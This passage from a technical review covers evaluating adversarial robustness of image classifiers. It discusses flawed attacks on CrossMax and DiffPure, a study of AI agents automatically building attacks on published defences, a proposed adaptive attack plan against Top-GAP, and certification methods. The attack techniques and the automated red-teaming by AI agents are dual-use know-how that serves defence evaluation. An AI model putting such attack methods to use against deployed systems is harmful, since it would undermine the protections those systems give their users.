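Replacing CrossMax with a mean while crafting the adversarial examples produced the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, even though the examples then had to fool the real network, which still used CrossMax. The original attack had also passed the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues on only 60% of pictures, which was an earlier warning sign.

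Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes that make sense to people. Their model's gradients did make sense to people, yet most of its apparent robustness disappeared. A clean heatmap from a background-suppressing network is therefore also weak evidence of robustness.

An early version of the attackers' evaluation reduced accuracy to almost zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that it mistakenly exceeded the perturbation budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

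Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under attacks that stay within the budget. The 13.6% comes from a weaker model, so the two results are compatible, but nobody has run the same series of attacks on the stronger version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program.

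### Diffusion models that clean the picture

Before Nieradzik and colleagues, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) made a similar argument from the Square attack. It tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each incoming picture, removes it with a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step), and then classifies the result. The paper reported that DiffPure was far more accurate under Square than the undefended classifier, and more accurate under Square than under AutoAttack. It concluded that these results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking".

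Later evaluations lowered the robustness estimates anyway. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients was more effective than AutoAttack against such defences. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found errors in the code earlier researchers had used to compute gradients through the diffusion model. Some programs averaged over too few random draws, some used slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes, and some left out part of the gradient.

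How to count a success is a separate problem, because the same adversarial example may work on one random run and fail on the next. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for DiffPure at 8/255:

| A picture counts as robust if the answer is right | Earlier figure | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| On a single run | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| On all ten runs | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| By majority vote over ten runs | – | 39.45% |

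The second row applies to a system that lets an attacker submit a picture repeatedly, and the third applies to one that votes before it answers. Comparing the 62.11% directly with the 17.19% would mix the effect of better gradients with that of a stricter test. The same caution applies to MimicDiffusion, a related defence whose accuracy fell from a published 92.67% to 2.73% in a test that counted one error in 128 runs as a failure. Under a majority vote, its accuracy was 25.78%, still far below the published figure.

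The 36.91% comes from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that averaging gradients over all random runs misleads an attack, and that the attack should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues disagree. With corrected gradients, the DiffHammer attack and the plain averaged attack differed by only three pictures out of 256 on DiffPure under majority vote, and the plain attack did clearly better on another purifier. At least in these tests, correct gradients mattered more than a specialised strategy.

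Kassis and colleagues also broke DiffPure almost completely with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. That attack limits the perceptual difference between images rather than the change to each pixel, so it doesn't lower the bound at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard purifiers fall to 0.0% under this attack and presents a newer purifier that holds up substantially better.

Even a careful adaptive attack can stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, using exact gradients wherever possible and BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running the attack longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15.

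### AI agents as attackers

If every defence needs its own attack, the number of skilled attackers limits how many defences get a proper test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI agents could build these attacks. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack.

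Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the exercises (54%) and better on the real code (21%, or 11 of 51). For the real code, the second model's progress shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
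| Break it with PGD | 11 |

Much of the difficulty came from old or messy code. But the agent never found the right fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, and finding such fixes is the skill that a test of Top-GAP would need most.

These models are now old, so 21% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented language-model attacks which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. The 2020 warning against automation still applies to a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but an agent can read the code and change its attack. An agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in 2025, so there is little reason not to try one.

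### A proposed evaluation for Top-GAP

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on Top-GAP. The plan that follows is a proposal and remains untested.

The attacker should start with the network's exact gradients and a margin loss, targeting each of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. A hundred restarts would be a sensible start, because that number almost completely broke the CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing.

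The next attack deals with the top-k selection. Let T(M, K) be the mean of the K highest values in a class map M. For a true class y and a target class t, the attacker raises:

L = T(Mₜ, K) − T(M_y, K)

When K equals the network's own k, this is the ordinary margin between two logits. When K equals the number of positions, it is the margin under average pooling, and every position receives gradient. For a fixed target, the average-pooling margin gives the same gradient as BPDA with average pooling on the backward pass, because the margin's derivative with respect to each logit is always 1 or −1. In either case, the attacker must judge success on the real network.

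In an earlier example, changing three squares together would have brought a background position into the top k, but neither Square nor PGD could find that combination. Average pooling passes gradient to that position, so PGD can make all three changes together.

Average pooling also has a drawback, because it rewards the attacker for raising thousands of values that will never reach the top k. A better attack might start with K at its maximum and gradually lower it to k. ISNet and networks trained with gradient penalties have no selection step, so the attacker could instead average gradients over random points near the image.

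A transfer attack would test whether the ℓ1 penalty masks the gradients. The attacker creates adversarial examples on a *twin*, a network with the same layers but without the penalty, and tries them on the original. Training the twin from scratch may not work well, since Nieradzik found that the pyramid and top-k mean greatly lower accuracy without the ℓ1 term. It would be safer to copy the trained Top-GAP network and continue training the copy without the penalty, which would also keep the two networks similar.

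If the twin's examples fool the classifier on many pictures that survived direct attack, the penalty has probably masked the gradients. If they fail, that is much weaker evidence against masking, because the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to the 2020 study. Lowering Top-GAP's 31.3% bound by transfer alone would require success on more than two thirds of pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also found that examples can transfer poorly between a robust and a non-robust network of the same design. The transferred pictures would still be useful as starting points for PGD.

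To find out whether the background is responsible for any gain, the attacker should run these attacks and Square on the bird photographs three times, changing only the bird, then only the background, then both. The results should include separate error rates for Top-GAP and an ordinary network, at several budgets small enough that the ordinary network still classifies some pictures correctly. If suppression works as intended, every kind of attack on the background should do much less damage to Top-GAP than to the ordinary network.

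A picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack, including Square and the transferred examples. Athalye and colleagues recommend this measure over the average for the best single attack. Testing on a picture can stop as soon as one attack succeeds. A separate program should check that each saved picture stays within the budget. With 1,000 test pictures and a result near 30%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

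### What only a certificate gives

Even if accuracy levelled off at 20% after all these attacks, the true robust accuracy could be lower. A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change to a particular picture alters the classifier's answer. The share of pictures that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If that share were 12% and accuracy under attack were 20%, robust accuracy would be between 12% and 20%.

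*Randomised smoothing* is a way to get certificates for large networks. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it for ℓ2 budgets. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of:

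R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the worst case, the wrong answers all lie beyond a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture. With σ = 0.25, the picture would have to move 0.58 before half the copies crossed it.

The probability p comes from sampling, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong, and large distances need many copies. The table assumes the best case, in which every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture gets the same answer, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence. The last column converts the ℓ2 distance into the ℓ∞ budget that it covers:

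| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

Covering 8/255 this way would take about four trillion copies. With σ = 0.5, about 27,000 would be enough, but noise that strong hides much of the picture, so the classifier is unlikely to give every copy the same label. Larger pictures are harder to cover because the same ℓ∞ budget corresponds to a greater ℓ2 distance.

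The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, not to the original network. Suppose a one-pixel classifier is wrong only for pixel values between 0.510 and 0.511. For a pixel at 0.500 and σ = 0.25, only about 0.16% of noisy copies fall in that range. The smoothed classifier's answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of about 0.74, but the original classifier still gets 0.5105 wrong. A smoothed Top-GAP could likewise be provably robust even if the network that Nieradzik and colleagues tested was not.

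Smoothing could still help test the method. Researchers could train Top-GAP and an ordinary network on equally noisy pictures and compare how many certificates each receives. Masked gradients can't distort that comparison because smoothing uses only the predicted classes.

*Formal verification* can certify the original network. A simple method, interval propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the true class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the prediction. Top-GAP's selection step is easy to handle because the lowest possible logit is at least the mean of the k highest lower bounds in the map. If no value in the map can fall by more than 0.5, a logit of 4.0 stays at 3.5 or above.

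The earlier layers cause the difficulty. Suppose a unit subtracts one value from another, and the two always rise and fall by the same amount. Their difference never changes, but interval propagation treats them as independent and gives the difference a wide range. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the ranges for a deep, ordinarily trained network usually become too wide to prove anything.

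An exact method can avoid the errors by checking every on/off combination of the uncertain ReLU units. But 50 such units give about 10¹⁵ combinations, and the first layer of a typical CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 65,536 units. Practical verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but they work best on small networks or on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow. The software also needs checking, since Talluri reports that a test called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verifiers.
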